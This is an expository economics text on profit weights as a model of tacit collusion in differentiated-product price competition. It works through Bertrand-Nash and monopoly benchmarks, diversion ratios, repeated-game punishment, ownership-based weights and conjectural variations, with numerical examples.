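# Profit weights as a model of tacit collusion in price competition between differentiated products

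## Price competition, monopoly pricing and tacit collusion

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms hold their prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Economists often model it by supposing that each firm acts as if it cared about a fraction κ of its rivals' profits, called the profit weight. A weight of zero gives ordinary price competition, a weight of one gives the prices that a single owner of all the firms would choose, and values in between represent partial collusion. Economists disagree about whether real firms' behaviour justifies such a number, and about whether it can be recovered from market data. Both disputes depend on the competitive and monopoly prices, which serve as benchmarks, and on how firms might come to charge prices between them.

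### Differentiated products and the diversion ratio

Products are differentiated when buyers regard them as similar but not identical, such as two brands of beer, two breakfast cereals, or two airlines' flights on the same route at different hours. If one brewer raises its price a little, some drinkers switch to the other brand, some stop buying beer, and many carry on as before, so each brewer has some room to choose its own price. But if two firms with the same costs sell identical products, every buyer goes to the cheaper one, and the firms undercut each other until the price falls to cost.

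Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and the markup is price minus marginal cost. A firm that raises its price earns more on every unit it still sells but gives up the old markup on every unit it no longer sells. Its most profitable price is where these two effects balance.

Economists use the diversion ratio to measure where customers go when a product loses them. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define it as the number of customers who switch to a given rival product divided by the number who leave the original. If a price rise drives 100 customers away from brand A and 40 of them buy brand B, the diversion ratio from A to B is 0.4. Close substitutes have high diversion ratios, and their sellers tend to compete harder on price.

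Researchers can calculate the diversion ratio from an estimated model of demand or by surveying customers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed. The two methods can give different results, because the few customers who leave over a small price rise may differ from all those who would have to leave if the product vanished. Conlon and Mortimer found that, in a well-known set of car data, diversion ratios based on second choices understated the flow of buyers out of the market by around 30% compared with ratios based on small price changes.

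Diversion also occurs when a firm cuts its price. Some of its new customers come from its rival, which loses its markup on each of them. The firm bears none of that loss, so it has no reason to take it into account.

### Two benchmark prices

A small example makes the size of this effect visible. Two firms each have zero marginal cost, and each sells a quantity that depends on both prices:

q₁ = 100 − p₁ + 0.5p₂

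q₂ = 100 − p₂ + 0.5p₁

If firm 1 raises its price by 1, it loses one unit of sales and firm 2 gains half a unit, so the diversion ratio is 0.5. Because demand is linear, the ratio is the same at all prices. Conlon and Mortimer show that the only other model with a constant ratio is the plain logit, a standard model of how consumers choose among products. With zero cost, a firm's markup equals its price, and its profit is price times quantity.

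Suppose each firm looks only at its own profit. Firm 1 earns p₁(100 − p₁ + 0.5p₂). Taking firm 2's price as given, it maximises this by setting the derivative, 100 − 2p₁ + 0.5p₂, equal to zero, which gives

p₁ = 50 + 0.25p₂.

Firm 2 follows the same rule with the labels swapped. Both firms follow their rules only when each charges 66.67. Each then sells 66.67 units and earns 4,444. Neither can raise its current profit by changing only its own price, so this is the Bertrand-Nash outcome. It is named after Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician who wrote about price competition, and John Nash, who defined this kind of equilibrium in general.

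Now suppose one owner controls both firms and maximizes their total profit. At a common price p, each firm sells 100 − 0.5p and earns p(100 − 0.5p). The derivative of this profit is 100 − p, so profit is highest at a price of 100. In this joint monopoly outcome, each firm sells 50 units and earns 5,000. The price elevation, the amount by which the price exceeds the Bertrand-Nash price, is 33.33.

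The gap between the Bertrand-Nash price of 66.67 and the monopoly price of 100 comes entirely from the diversion of sales between the firms. If firm 1 alone raises its price by 1 from the Bertrand-Nash level, its own profit falls by 1, while firm 2 sells half a unit more at 66.67 and gains 33.33. The increase would raise joint profit by 32.33, but firm 1 has no incentive to make it because its own profit would fall.

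A single owner would collect both amounts. In Conlon and Mortimer's pricing condition for a firm with several products, the diverted profit is an opportunity cost equal to the diversion ratio times the markup on the other product. At the joint monopoly prices, each extra unit of product 1 displaces half a sale of product 2, so the opportunity cost is 0.5 × 100 = 50. The owner therefore prices product 1 as if it cost 50 to make, although it costs nothing. A profit weight between zero and one makes a firm that owns only one of the products count part of this opportunity cost when it sets its price.

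### Higher prices without an agreement

Both firms would prefer a profit of 5,000 to one of 4,444. But if they compete only once, neither has a reason to keep its price at 100. When firm 2 charges 100, firm 1's most profitable price is 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 75.

| Situation | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the Bertrand-Nash price | 66.67 | 66.67 | 4,444 |
| Both firms at the joint monopoly price | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
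| One firm undercuts: the undercutting firm | 75 | 75 | 5,625 |
| One firm undercuts: its rival | 100 | 37.5 | 3,750 |

The firms cannot use a contract to hold the price at 100, since competition law generally forbids price-fixing and no court will enforce an illegal agreement. The price will stay at 100 only if keeping it there is in each firm's own interest.

Firms in most markets compete repeatedly, and a firm that expects its rival to retaliate may decide not to undercut it. This is the standard economic account of tacit collusion, and Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) lay it out in detail in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. They point out that the term is a little misleading, because the firms need not communicate and their conduct may not be "collusion" in the legal sense. Economists use the word because the resulting prices can look like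 those of a cartel.

In the simplest version, each firm follows a trigger strategy. It charges the collusive price as long as every firm has done so, and returns permanently to the Bertrand-Nash price after any deviation. In the example, a firm that undercuts earns 5,625 instead of 5,000 in that period, a one-time gain of 625. In every later period it earns 4,444 instead of 5,000, a loss of 556.

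Whether undercutting is profitable depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit received next period. If δ is 0.9, the stream of future losses is worth 5,000 today, far more than the 625 gained by undercutting. If δ is 0.3, the same stream is worth only 238, and undercutting is profitable. For a firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely, δ depends only on the interest rate and the time between pricing decisions. At 5% a year, it is about 0.95 for a firm that sets prices annually and about 0.999 for one that sets them weekly. This is one reason frequent interaction makes collusion easier.

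Firms can sustain collusion only if each gains no more by undercutting now than it loses through later punishment. This condition is the incentive constraint, which Asker and Nocke also call the "no-cheating constraint" in their survey, *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues*. In their version, the value of continuing to collude must be at least as large as one period's profit from cheating plus the discounted value of what follows.

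The argument holds only if there is no known last period. If the firms knew which period was the last, both would charge 66.67 in it, because neither could be punished afterwards. They would do so whatever happened earlier, so the threat of returning to 66.67 would not deter either firm from undercutting in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both firms would charge 66.67 from the start.

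Firms must also be willing to carry out their threats. They would be willing to return to Bertrand-Nash prices, because a firm whose rival charges 66.67 can do no better than charge 66.67 itself. Harsher punishments can support higher prices. Ivaldi and colleagues mention temporary price wars that push profits below the normal competitive level, and retaliation aimed at one company. In the European case *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted company's vessels. Such measures also hurt the firms that use them, so those firms need a longer-run reason to carry them out.

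When two firms sell identical products at equal cost, a firm that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole market, doubles its profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the two firms can sustain any price up to the monopoly price if the discount factor δ is at least one half, and no price above cost if δ is lower. With three firms the threshold rises to two thirds. They add that such a sharp threshold is specific to this simple case. More generally, firms that give more weight to the future can sustain higher prices, and for some values of δ they can sustain some collusion but not the full monopoly price. A profit weight between zero and one is meant to capture this partial collusion.

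Differentiation has no clear effect on how easily firms collude. In the running example, a firm that undercuts the monopoly price raises its profit by only an eighth, whereas undercutting would double its profit if the products were identical. But the punishment is also milder, because the firm still earns 4,444 instead of nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues call the overall impact "quite ambiguous".

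None of this explains how firms arrive at a collusive price without discussing it. If δ is 0.9, the two firms in the example could sustain a price of 70, 85 or 100, and the theory doesn't determine which. Asker and Nocke regard the idea that tacit collusion arises by itself as "a somewhat unsatisfactory conjecture".

Their main exception is the petrol market in Perth, Australia, which David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied using daily station prices from 2001 to 2015. Stations there had to commit to their prices a day ahead and post them on a government website, Fuelwatch. The site was meant to help motorists find cheap petrol, but it also let the chains watch one another. Prices moved in cycles, jumping suddenly and then falling slowly. In 2009 BP began making its jumps on Wednesdays at a large share of its stations. By mid-2010 Caltex, the next-largest chain, was following on Thursdays.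 BP then cut back its costly Wednesday jumps, and at times skipped them altogether to test whether the others would still raise their prices. Eventually the market settled on Thursday jumps, and margins were higher than before.

Firms can learn to coordinate through their prices alone, but in Perth it took years. Coordinating without communication was also difficult in a laboratory experiment by David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn, which Asker and Nocke describe. Pairs of subjects playing a simplified pricing game reached the high price in fewer than 10% of cases when they could not communicate, and in more than 80% when they could chat freely.

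### What outsiders can observe

Perth was unusually easy to study because BP's experiments left a visible pattern in the timing of price changes. In most industries, the evidence is less clear. A researcher or competition authority can usually observe firms' prices and the quantities they sold, but not their marginal costs or the strategies behind the prices.

An outsider who doesn't know the firms' marginal costs can't tell competition from monopoly by observing prices and sales, even with exact knowledge of the two demand equations. Suppose both firms charge 100 and sell 50 units. If marginal cost is zero, this is the joint monopoly outcome. If marginal cost is 50, it is the Bertrand-Nash outcome, because two independent firms with that cost would each charge 100. If marginal cost is 25, the observed price lies between the Bertrand-Nash price of 83.33 and the joint monopoly price of 112.50.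 Company accounts seldom settle the matter because they mostly record average costs over a period, not the cost of the next unit.

Strategies are even harder to observe. If the threat of punishment deters firms from undercutting, the punishment never happens, so a successful trigger strategy may leave no price war in the data. Two industries could charge the same price for years under different threats, or one could be colluding while the other had high costs. After surveying two decades of research, Asker and Nocke call the predictive power of collusion theory "poor" and say its mapping to data is not very well developed.

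An economist who wants to know how collusive an industry is therefore has to work from a demand curve, some prices and rough guesses about cost. Can one number inferred from these summarise how far the firms have moved from competition towards monopoly?

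## How a profit weight changes prices

The number that economists most often choose for this purpose is the profit weight, κ. With two firms, firm 1 chooses its price to maximise

π₁ + κπ₂,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two firms' profits, and it takes firm 2's price as given. Firm 2 does the same with the labels swapped. Managers need not feel any goodwill towards a competitor for the model to apply. Their prices only have to come out where such goodwill would put them.

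### The pricing formula

Suppose firm 1 raises its price a little. Besides the usual effects on its own profit, it now counts a fraction κ of the markup that firm 2 earns on customers who switch. Its best price is the one at which these effects cancel out:

q₁ + (p₁ − c₁) × ∂q₁/∂p₁ + κ(p₂ − c₂) × ∂q₂/∂p₁ = 0.

Here c stands for marginal cost, ∂q₁/∂p₁ is the change in firm 1's sales per unit of its own price rise (a negative number), and ∂q₂/∂p₁ is the change in firm 2's sales. If we divide every term by the sales that firm 1 loses, the condition becomes a formula for its markup:

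p₁ − c₁ = q₁/(−∂q₁/∂p₁) + κ × D₁₂ × (p₂ − c₂).

D₁₂ is the diversion ratio from firm 1 to firm 2. The first term on the right depends only on firm 1's own demand, and it is the whole markup when κ is zero. The second term is κ times the opportunity cost that a single owner of both products would count in full. A profit weight therefore affects price only if customers switch between the two products and the rival earns a margin on those who switch.

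In the running example cost is zero, a price rise of 1 loses one sale, and the diversion ratio is 0.5, so the formula reduces to p₁ = q₁ + 0.5κp₂. Substituting the demand equation for q₁ gives firm 1's best price for any price of firm 2:

p₁ = 50 + 0.25(1 + κ)p₂.

Suppose both firms start at the Bertrand-Nash price of 66.67 and then each adopts a weight of 0.5. If firm 2 stayed at 66.67, firm 1 would raise its price to 75. But firm 2 raises its price too, which gives firm 1 a reason to go higher, and they settle at 80. At any common weight the price is

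p = 100/(1.5 − 0.5κ).

At 80 each firm sells 60 units. The own-demand term is 60, and the rival's term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 20.

| Weight κ | Price | Profit per firm | Share of the price rise to monopoly | Share of the profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.67 | 4,444 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.26 | 72.99 | 4,635 | 19% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 4,800 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 88.89 | 4,938 | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

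### Why the weight is not a share of the collusive price rise

In the example, raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 moves the price 40% of the way to its monopoly level and profit 64% of the way.

The firms' share of the full price rise to the monopoly level is smaller than κ because each firm applies κ to its rival's current markup, which is still below the monopoly level. In this example the share equals κ times the price as a fraction of the monopoly price, so a weight of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The share of the profit gain is larger than the share of the price rise because profit changes little near its maximum. The shortfall in profit is proportional to the square of the shortfall in price, so at κ = 0.5 the firms forgo 60% of the price rise but only 0.6² = 36% of the profit gain. The share of the profit gain they achieve, here 0.64, is the profit-gain index, Δ, which researchers often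 report when they simulate pricing algorithms. Reading this Δ as a profit weight would overstate κ, which is only 0.5.

The relation between weight and price also depends on how readily buyers switch. Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2015), in *Cooperation in a differentiated duopoly when information is dispersed*, use a demand system that isolates this effect. Each firm sells

qᵢ = 2θ − pᵢ + d(pⱼ − pᵢ),

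where θ measures the size of the market and d measures how strongly buyers respond to a price difference. The diversion ratio is d/(1 + d). With θ = 100 and d = 1, the quantities are exactly double those in the running example and the prices are the same. When the two prices are equal, d drops out, so the joint monopoly price is 100 whatever the diversion ratio. The next table applies a weight of 0.5 at three levels of diversion.

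| Diversion ratio | Bertrand-Nash price | Price at κ = 0.5 | Share of the price rise | Share of the profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.89 | 94.12 | 47% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 66.67 | 80 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 33.33 | 50 | 25% | 44% |

The profit weight raises prices by 6% among weak substitutes and by 50% among close substitutes. The larger increase still closes a smaller share of the gap to the monopoly price, because competition between close substitutes had pushed their prices much further below it. Two industries with the same κ of 0.5 can differ in how collusive they are, whether measured by price or by profit.

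Firms can also reach the price of 80 without giving any weight to each other's profits. Suppose they choose quantities instead of prices, each treating the other's output as fixed, as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model. Because each firm expects its rival's output to stay the same, it expects the rival's price to fall when it expands its own sales, so it has less to gain from expanding. In the running example, each firm then sells 60 units at a price of 80. Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira show that in their demand system the Cournot outcome always matches the outcome of price-setting with a profit weight of d/(1 + d), which is the diversion ratio. An analyst who assumed price-setting when the firms chose quantities would report a profit weight of 0.5 for an industry with no collusion.

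Other kinds of behaviour fall between these cases. In *Competition for market share or for market size*, d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet let each firm choose a price and a quantity together, subject to two limits. The firm's relative price limits its share of the market, and the general price level limits the size of the market. Their measure of "competitive toughness" is the relative cost to the firm of the market-share limit. It covers price-setting and quantity-setting as special cases and, when the products are weak enough substitutes, sometimes the collusive outcome. Economists can add it to an estimated pricing equation as a conduct parameter, a number that measures how competitively firms behave. Several kinds of behaviour can therefore produce an intermediate price, and a positive κ describes that price without identifying which one produced it.

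### Negative weights

The formula also allows κ to be negative. A firm with a negative weight prefers its rival to earn less, so it prices below the Bertrand-Nash level. At κ = −1, each firm in the running example maximises the difference between its own profit and its rival's. The price falls to 50 and each firm earns 3,750.

Managers might behave this way if their pay or promotion depended on beating a competitor. Escrihuela-Villar (2015), in *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution*, notes that economists also interpret the weight as a degree of envy or altruism. In that paper, n identical firms sell the same product and choose quantities. The natural lower limit for the weight each firm puts on every rival is then −1/(n − 1), where price falls to marginal cost. This limit is −1 with two firms and −0.25 with five. Differentiated price-setters with a weight of −1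 still charge more than marginal cost, because some of their customers would not readily switch.

### Many products and many firms

Real firms sell several products and may treat some rivals more gently than others. The single number κ then becomes an internalisation matrix, a table with one profit weight for each ordered pair of firms. The entry κ₁₂ is the weight that firm 1 puts on firm 2's profit, and κ₂₁ is the weight in the other direction. Entries on the diagonal equal 1, because each firm counts its own profit in full. If firms A and B collude partially while firm C competes on its own, the matrix is:

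| Firm setting the price | Weight on A's profit | Weight on B's profit | Weight on C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | κ | 0 |
| B | κ | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find prices, we give each pair of products the weight that belongs to their owners. Let K_jk be the weight that the owner of product j puts on profit from product k, so that K_jk is 1 when one firm owns both. The condition for the price of product j is

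q_j + Σ_k K_jk × (p_k − c_k) × ∂q_k/∂p_j = 0,

where the sum runs over every product in the market. There is one such equation per product. Write S for the table whose entries are −∂q_k/∂p_j, and multiply it entry by entry with K. The markups of all products then follow in one step:

markups = (K ∘ S)⁻¹ q.

In the running example, with two products and a common weight κ, each product's markup is q/(1 − 0.5κ), where q is its sales. At κ = 0.5 and q = 60, the markup is 60/0.75 = 80, as before.

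Black, Crawford and colleagues (2004), in *A Virtual Stakes Approach to Measuring Competition In Product Markets*, set up a matrix of this kind and call its entries "virtual stakes", since a firm prices as if it owned part of its rivals. They point out that a researcher could let the weights differ by product, then test whether one weight per pair of firms is enough to fit the data. But five firms already have 20 weights between them, so a researcher usually has to impose some pattern.

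When the firms in a suspected coalition count one another's profits in full, a partner's products affect a firm's price in the same way as the firm's own other products do. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) proves this result and relies on it. The result holds for any demand system, provided that membership of a firm or coalition carries no information about product characteristics.

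### Unequal weights and efficient collusion

Since κ₁₂ and κ₂₁ can differ, we can ask which pairs of weights would suit the firms best. An outcome is efficient for two firms if no other prices would give one of them more profit without giving the other less. Suppose that in the running example firm 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on firm 2's profit, and firm 2 puts a weight of 0.5 on firm 1's. They charge 87.22 and 82.71 and earn 4,722 and 5,037. Firm 2 earns more because firm 1's larger weight leads it to set a higher price. These prices are not efficient, because if both firms raised their prices by 1, they would earn 4,732 and 5,056.

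The same argument works for firms with different costs and different demand. By the first-order condition, a small increase in firm 1's price costs firm 1 exactly κ₁₂ for each unit of profit that firm 2 gains. A small increase in firm 2's price costs firm 2 exactly κ₂₁ for each unit that firm 1 gains. Now let both raise their prices, in such proportions that firm 2 gains 1 from firm 1's increase while firm 1 gains x from firm 2's. On balance firm 1 gains x − κ₁₂ and firm 2 gains 1 − κ₂₁x. Both amounts are positive if x lies between κ₁₂ and 1/κ₂₁, and there is room for such an x whenever κ₁₂ × κ₂₁ is less than 1. If the product is greater than 1, both firms gain by cutting their prices instead. An outcome can be efficient only if

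κ₁₂ × κ₂₁ = 1.

Two weights below one fail this condition. If firm 1's weight is 0.8, efficiency requires firm 2's weight to be 1.25, which means firm 2 values its rival's profit above its own. In the example, the prices are then 97.07 and 104.60, and firm 1 earns 5,361 while firm 2 earns 4,596. Their total profit is slightly below the monopoly total of 10,000, but without a side payment neither firm can earn more unless the other earns less.

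The two numbers are reciprocals because both measure the rate at which one firm's profit can be traded for the other's, but in opposite directions. Black and colleagues derive this rate by having each firm maximise its own profit while ensuring that its rivals earn at least the profits the arrangement allots them. The weight on a rival measures how much more the firm could earn if that rival's guaranteed profit were one unit lower. If firm 1 could gain 0.8 for each unit that firm 2 gave up, firm 2 could gain 1.25 for each unit that firm 1 gave up.

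Fan and Sullivan, in *Measuring Competition with a Flexible Supply Model*, observe that two reciprocal profit weights can't both measure how much firms collude, because one falls when the other rises. They interpret such weights as reflecting differences between the firms, such as bargaining power. A common weight of κ = 0.5 does describe partial collusion, but it doesn't explain why firms able to coordinate would pass up gains available to both. The natural explanation is that higher prices would make undercutting too tempting, a limit that the objective π₁ + κπ₂ does not include.

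### Sympathy, cooperation and conjectures

Francis Edgeworth proposed the formula in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881, long before it was used in competition economics. He was considering how two parties divide the gains from a contract. In a passage quoted in Money and Banking's *Common Ownership*, he supposes that the parties are not purely "economic" agents but feel some sympathy with each other's interests. A party with utility P would then maximise P plus λ times the other's utility, "where λ is a coefficient of effective sympathy". Edgeworth had in mind domestic life, and perhaps one day politics, and did not apply the idea to firms setting prices. In 1973 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced a similar expression to the study of two competing firms and called its weight the coefficient of cooperation. In the version Escrihuela-Villar gives for n firms, each firm adds α times its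 rivals' average profit to its own, so the weight on each rival is κ = α/(n − 1).

By then economists could also describe outcomes between competition and monopoly with conjectural variations, which the statistician Arthur Bowley introduced in 1924. A conjectural variation is a firm's assumed belief about how much its rivals will change their price or output when it changes its own. In the usual version, n firms choose quantities, and each expects one extra unit of its own output to change the industry's total by 1 + λ, where λ is unrelated to Edgeworth's. If λ is zero, the firm expects no reaction, and the result is Cournot's. If λ is n − 1, it expects every rival to match the extra unit, so it restricts output as a monopolist would. If λ is −1, it expects its rivals to cut output by as much as it adds, so it believes it can't affect the market price and behaves like a perfectly competitive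 firm.

The firms in this model choose simultaneously, so none can react to another's choice. Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, warns that the approach should strike readers as "quite an unnatural idea", because a firm's belief about its rival's reaction comes from outside the model. Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook goes further, saying that it is irrational to expect any reaction in a game played once. In 1985, Andrew Daughety tried to restate the conjecture to fit simultaneous choice, as a firm's belief about how its rival would respond to what the rival expects the firm to do. With identical products, requiring such beliefs to be correct left only Cournot's outcome.

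Some researchers kept estimating conjectures anyway. According to Black and colleagues, Timothy Bresnahan defended this in 1989 by arguing that the estimates describe how firms behave, whatever the firms believe.

Profit weights avoid the logical problem. Each firm takes its rivals' prices as given and maximizes its own objective, so the outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for any set of weights. Black and colleagues apply Daughety's consistency requirement to their virtual stakes and find that every set of stakes satisfies it. But applying the requirement means taking the altered objective as given, so an unexplained motive replaces the unexplained belief. Fan and Sullivan object that the firms in these models are still independent, and that "it is unclear why they include their competitors' profits".

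With identical firms, the two approaches also produce the same numbers. Escrihuela-Villar proves this for firms that choose quantities of the same product. Let P be the market price, P′ the change in price per extra unit of total output (a negative number), and q the output of each firm. A firm with conjecture λ believes that one more unit of its own output changes the price by (1 + λ)P′, so it produces until

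P + (1 + λ)qP′ = marginal cost.

A firm with profit weight κ expects no reaction from its rivals. It counts the fall in revenue on its own q units, and a fraction κ of the same fall at each of its n − 1 rivals, so it produces until

P + [1 + κ(n − 1)]qP′ = marginal cost.

The two conditions match when λ = κ(n − 1). With two firms, the conjecture and the weight are the same number.

The result carries over to two identical firms that set prices. Suppose firm 1 believes that firm 2 will raise its price by v whenever firm 1 raises its own by 1. In the running example, firm 1 then expects to keep 0.5v more sales, worth 0.5vp₁, than if firm 2's price stayed fixed. A profit weight of κ instead adds 0.5κp₂ to firm 1's objective for the same price rise. The two amounts are equal when the firms charge the same price and v = κ. A belief of v = 0.5 and a profit weight of κ = 0.5 each lead to a price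 of 80.

Once the firms differ, the match breaks down. The belief multiplies firm 1's own markup, while the weight multiplies firm 2's. With the demand of the running example, the conversion becomes

v₁ = κ₁₂ × (p₂ − c₂)/(p₁ − c₁).

If firm 2 has a marginal cost of 40 and firm 1 has a marginal cost of zero, weights of 0.5 on both sides lead to prices of 82.91 for firm 1 and 101.09 for firm 2. To reach the same prices through beliefs, firm 1 would have to expect firm 2 to match 37% of a price rise, and firm 2 would have to expect firm 1 to match 68%. The same beliefs no longer reproduce the profit-weight prices when costs change. If firm 2's cost falls to 20, its price drops to 90.55 with the weights held at 0.5, but only to 92.41 with the beliefs held fixed. A researcher could therefore fit the first set of prices perfectly with either model and still predict the wrong price after a change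 in costs.

### Weights from ownership and pay

When one firm owns shares in another, a profit weight can represent an actual financial interest. If firm 1 owns 20% of firm 2's shares and has no say in how firm 2 is run, its total return is its own profit plus 0.2 times firm 2's, so κ₁₂ = 0.2. Firm 2 owns nothing in firm 1, so κ₂₁ = 0. With these weights, firm 1 in the running example would charge 70.27 and firm 2 67.57.

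A shareholder with influence also changes what the other firm does. Hunold and Schlütter (2019), in *Vertical Financial Interest and Corporate Influence*, work out the effect for a supplier that owns part of a customer, but the algebra is the same for two rivals. They follow Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop in assuming that managers maximise a weighted sum of their shareholders' returns, where each shareholder's weight is its degree of influence. Suppose firm 1 has a share α of firm 2's profit and a degree of influence β over its managers, while firm 2's remaining owner has no other interests in the industry. Firm 2's managers then maximise

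β(π₁ + απ₂) + (1 − β)π₂.

Dividing by the total weight on π₂ gives

κ₂₁ = β/(1 − β(1 − α)).

With a 20% stake and 20% influence, the profit weight is 0.2/0.84, or about 0.24. Firm 2 gives this weight to firm 1's profit although it owns no part of firm 1. Both prices in the running example rise to about 72.

Under common ownership, the profit weight has a literal source in investors who hold shares in several competitors. Suppose an investor owns 20% of each of two rival firms and has influence in proportion to those shares. If a single person with no stake in the rival owns the other 80% of each firm, O'Brien and Salop's approach gives a profit weight of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. If a thousand small shareholders split that 80% equally instead, the weight is about 0.98, because none of them has enough influence to offset the large investor. The size of the weight therefore depends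 on an assumption about who controls the managers, and voting rights don't settle that. Hunold and Schlütter mention share classes that carry ten votes or none, and institutional investors who press their views on executives in private.

Even full ownership may not produce a weight of one. Hunold and Schlütter cite work by Gregory Crawford and colleagues on American television, in which the distribution arm of an integrated company appeared to count only 79% of the profit of its own programming arm. Poor management or rivalry between divisions could explain a weight below one.

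Pay contracts can also create a weight, and an owner may want one for purely selfish reasons. In Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira's model, each owner first fixes how much weight the manager must give to the rival's profit, and the managers then set prices. A manager with a positive weight charges more, and the rival's manager responds by charging more too. In the running example, the owner of firm 1 would choose a weight of about 0.26 even if firm 2's manager had a weight of zero. When both owners choose, each chooses a weight of one third, and the price is 75. This works only if the owner can commit to the contract and the rival knows about it, since an owner who could secretly tell the manager to ignore the rival's profit would gain by doing so. Two separately owned firms that collude tacitly have no such shares or contracts, so only the threat of retaliation can justify the weight.

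## The profit weight implied by a repeated game between two equal firms

Suppose two firms care only about their own profits, and both will return to the Bertrand-Nash price forever if either one undercuts. This threat lets them hold their prices above that level. A profit weight κ can describe the same prices. For two equal firms with linear demand, a short formula gives the κ that corresponds to a given discount factor.

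### The highest price that the threat can sustain

Let each firm have zero cost and sell

qᵢ = a − pᵢ + dpⱼ,

where a is the level of demand and d, which lies between zero and one, is the diversion ratio. The running example has a = 100 and d = 0.5. The Bertrand-Nash price is pᴺ = a/(2 − d). Suppose both firms charge pᴺ + x, so that x is the price elevation.

A firm that decides to undercut chooses its most profitable price against a rival who is still charging pᴺ + x. That price is lower than the collusive one by x(2 − d)/2. With this demand, a firm's profit falls short of its maximum by the square of the distance between its price and the best price, so the one-period gain from undercutting is

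x²(2 − d)²/4.

At the joint monopoly price in the running example, x is 33.33 and the formula gives the familiar gain of 625.

In each later period the firm earns the Bertrand-Nash profit instead of the collusive profit, and loses

dpᴺx − (1 − d)x².

The first term is what a firm gains from its rival's higher price, which sends it dx extra customers worth pᴺ each. The second term allows for the sales that both firms lose as their prices rise together. A loss of one unit in every later period is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so the incentive constraint is

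x²(2 − d)²/4 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [dpᴺx − (1 − d)x²].

The gain from undercutting grows with the square of x, while for small x the loss grows roughly in proportion to x, so small elevations are very easy to sustain. If the firms in the running example charge only 1 above the Bertrand-Nash price, undercutting brings in 0.56 once and costs 32.83 in every later period, so a discount factor of 0.02 is enough to deter it. With identical products, even small elevations can't be sustained at low discount factors, which is why only that case has a sharp threshold, at a discount factor of one half.

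The firms can raise x until the two sides of the constraint are equal. Dividing both sides by x and solving gives the highest sustainable elevation:

x = 4δdpᴺ/[(2 − d)² − δd²].

If δ is 0.3, x is 18.39 and the price is 85.06. A firm that undercuts that price gains 190 but then loses 444 in each later period, and those losses also have a present value of 190.

### From the price to the weight

A common profit weight leads both firms to charge a/(2 − d − dκ). Setting this equal to pᴺ + x and solving for κ gives

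κ(δ) = 4δ(2 − d)/[(2 − d)² + δd(4 − d)].

The weight reaches 1 when the discount factor is

δ* = (2 − d)²/(8 − 8d + d²).

For the running example, the results are as follows.

| Discount factor δ | Price elevation | Highest sustainable price | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.99 | 72.66 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 12.12 | 78.79 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 18.39 | 85.06 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 24.81 | 91.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 31.37 | 98.04 | 0.96 |
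| 0.53 (δ*) | 33.33 | 100 | 1 |

The two models give the same price but different reasons why neither firm undercuts it. For a firm with a profit weight of 0.65, charging 85.06 is the best reply to a rival charging 85.06. A self-interested firm with a δ of 0.3 could earn more this period by charging less, but doesn't only because that would reduce its later profits.

The diversion ratio has little effect on this conversion. At δ = 0.3 the implied weight is 0.62 when d is 0.2 and 0.65 when d is 0.7, although the price elevations are very different. The critical value δ* rises only from 0.50 for nearly unrelated products to 0.58 at d = 0.7. (The formula for δ* assumes that a firm whose rival undercuts the monopoly price still sells something, which is true for d up to about 0.73.)

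The implied κ does not depend on the level of demand, a. If a doubles permanently, every price doubles, and both the gain from undercutting and the losses from punishment quadruple. The same two firms would therefore have the same κ in a small town and a large city. This supports treating κ as a stable feature of an industry, at least when changes in demand are permanent.

Steady growth in demand raises κ because it makes future profits larger relative to today's. Pfaffermayr (1999), in *Conjectural Variation Models and Supergames with Price-Competition in a Differentiated Product Oligopoly*, includes growth in the discount factor. If the demand parameter a grows at a rate g per period, profits grow by a factor of (1 + g)², and the firms behave as if δ were δ(1 + g)². With a δ of 0.3, growth of 10% per period raises κ from 0.65 to 0.75, and a decline of 10% per period lowers it to 0.54. A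 risk of bankruptcy also lowers the effective discount factor, since a firm that may not survive has less to lose from a future price war.

### The weight depends on the punishment

Pfaffermayr also considers a stick-and-carrot punishment, which is a harsher threat than permanent reversion to the Bertrand-Nash price. After any deviation, both firms charge a very low price for one period and then go back to colluding. If either firm refuses to charge the low price, the punishment starts again.

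In the linear case, the most effective punishment price lies exactly as far below the Bertrand-Nash price as the collusive price lies above it. With δ = 0.2, the firms in the running example can sustain 90.37 by threatening one period at 42.96. Profit in that period would be 3,373 instead of 4,954. The difference is worth 316 today, which equals the gain from undercutting and also the gain from refusing to join the price war. The implied weight in Pfaffermayr's model is

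κ = 8δ(2 − d)/[(2 − d)² + 8δd],

up to a maximum of 1. Here it comes to 0.79, compared with 0.46 under permanent reversion.

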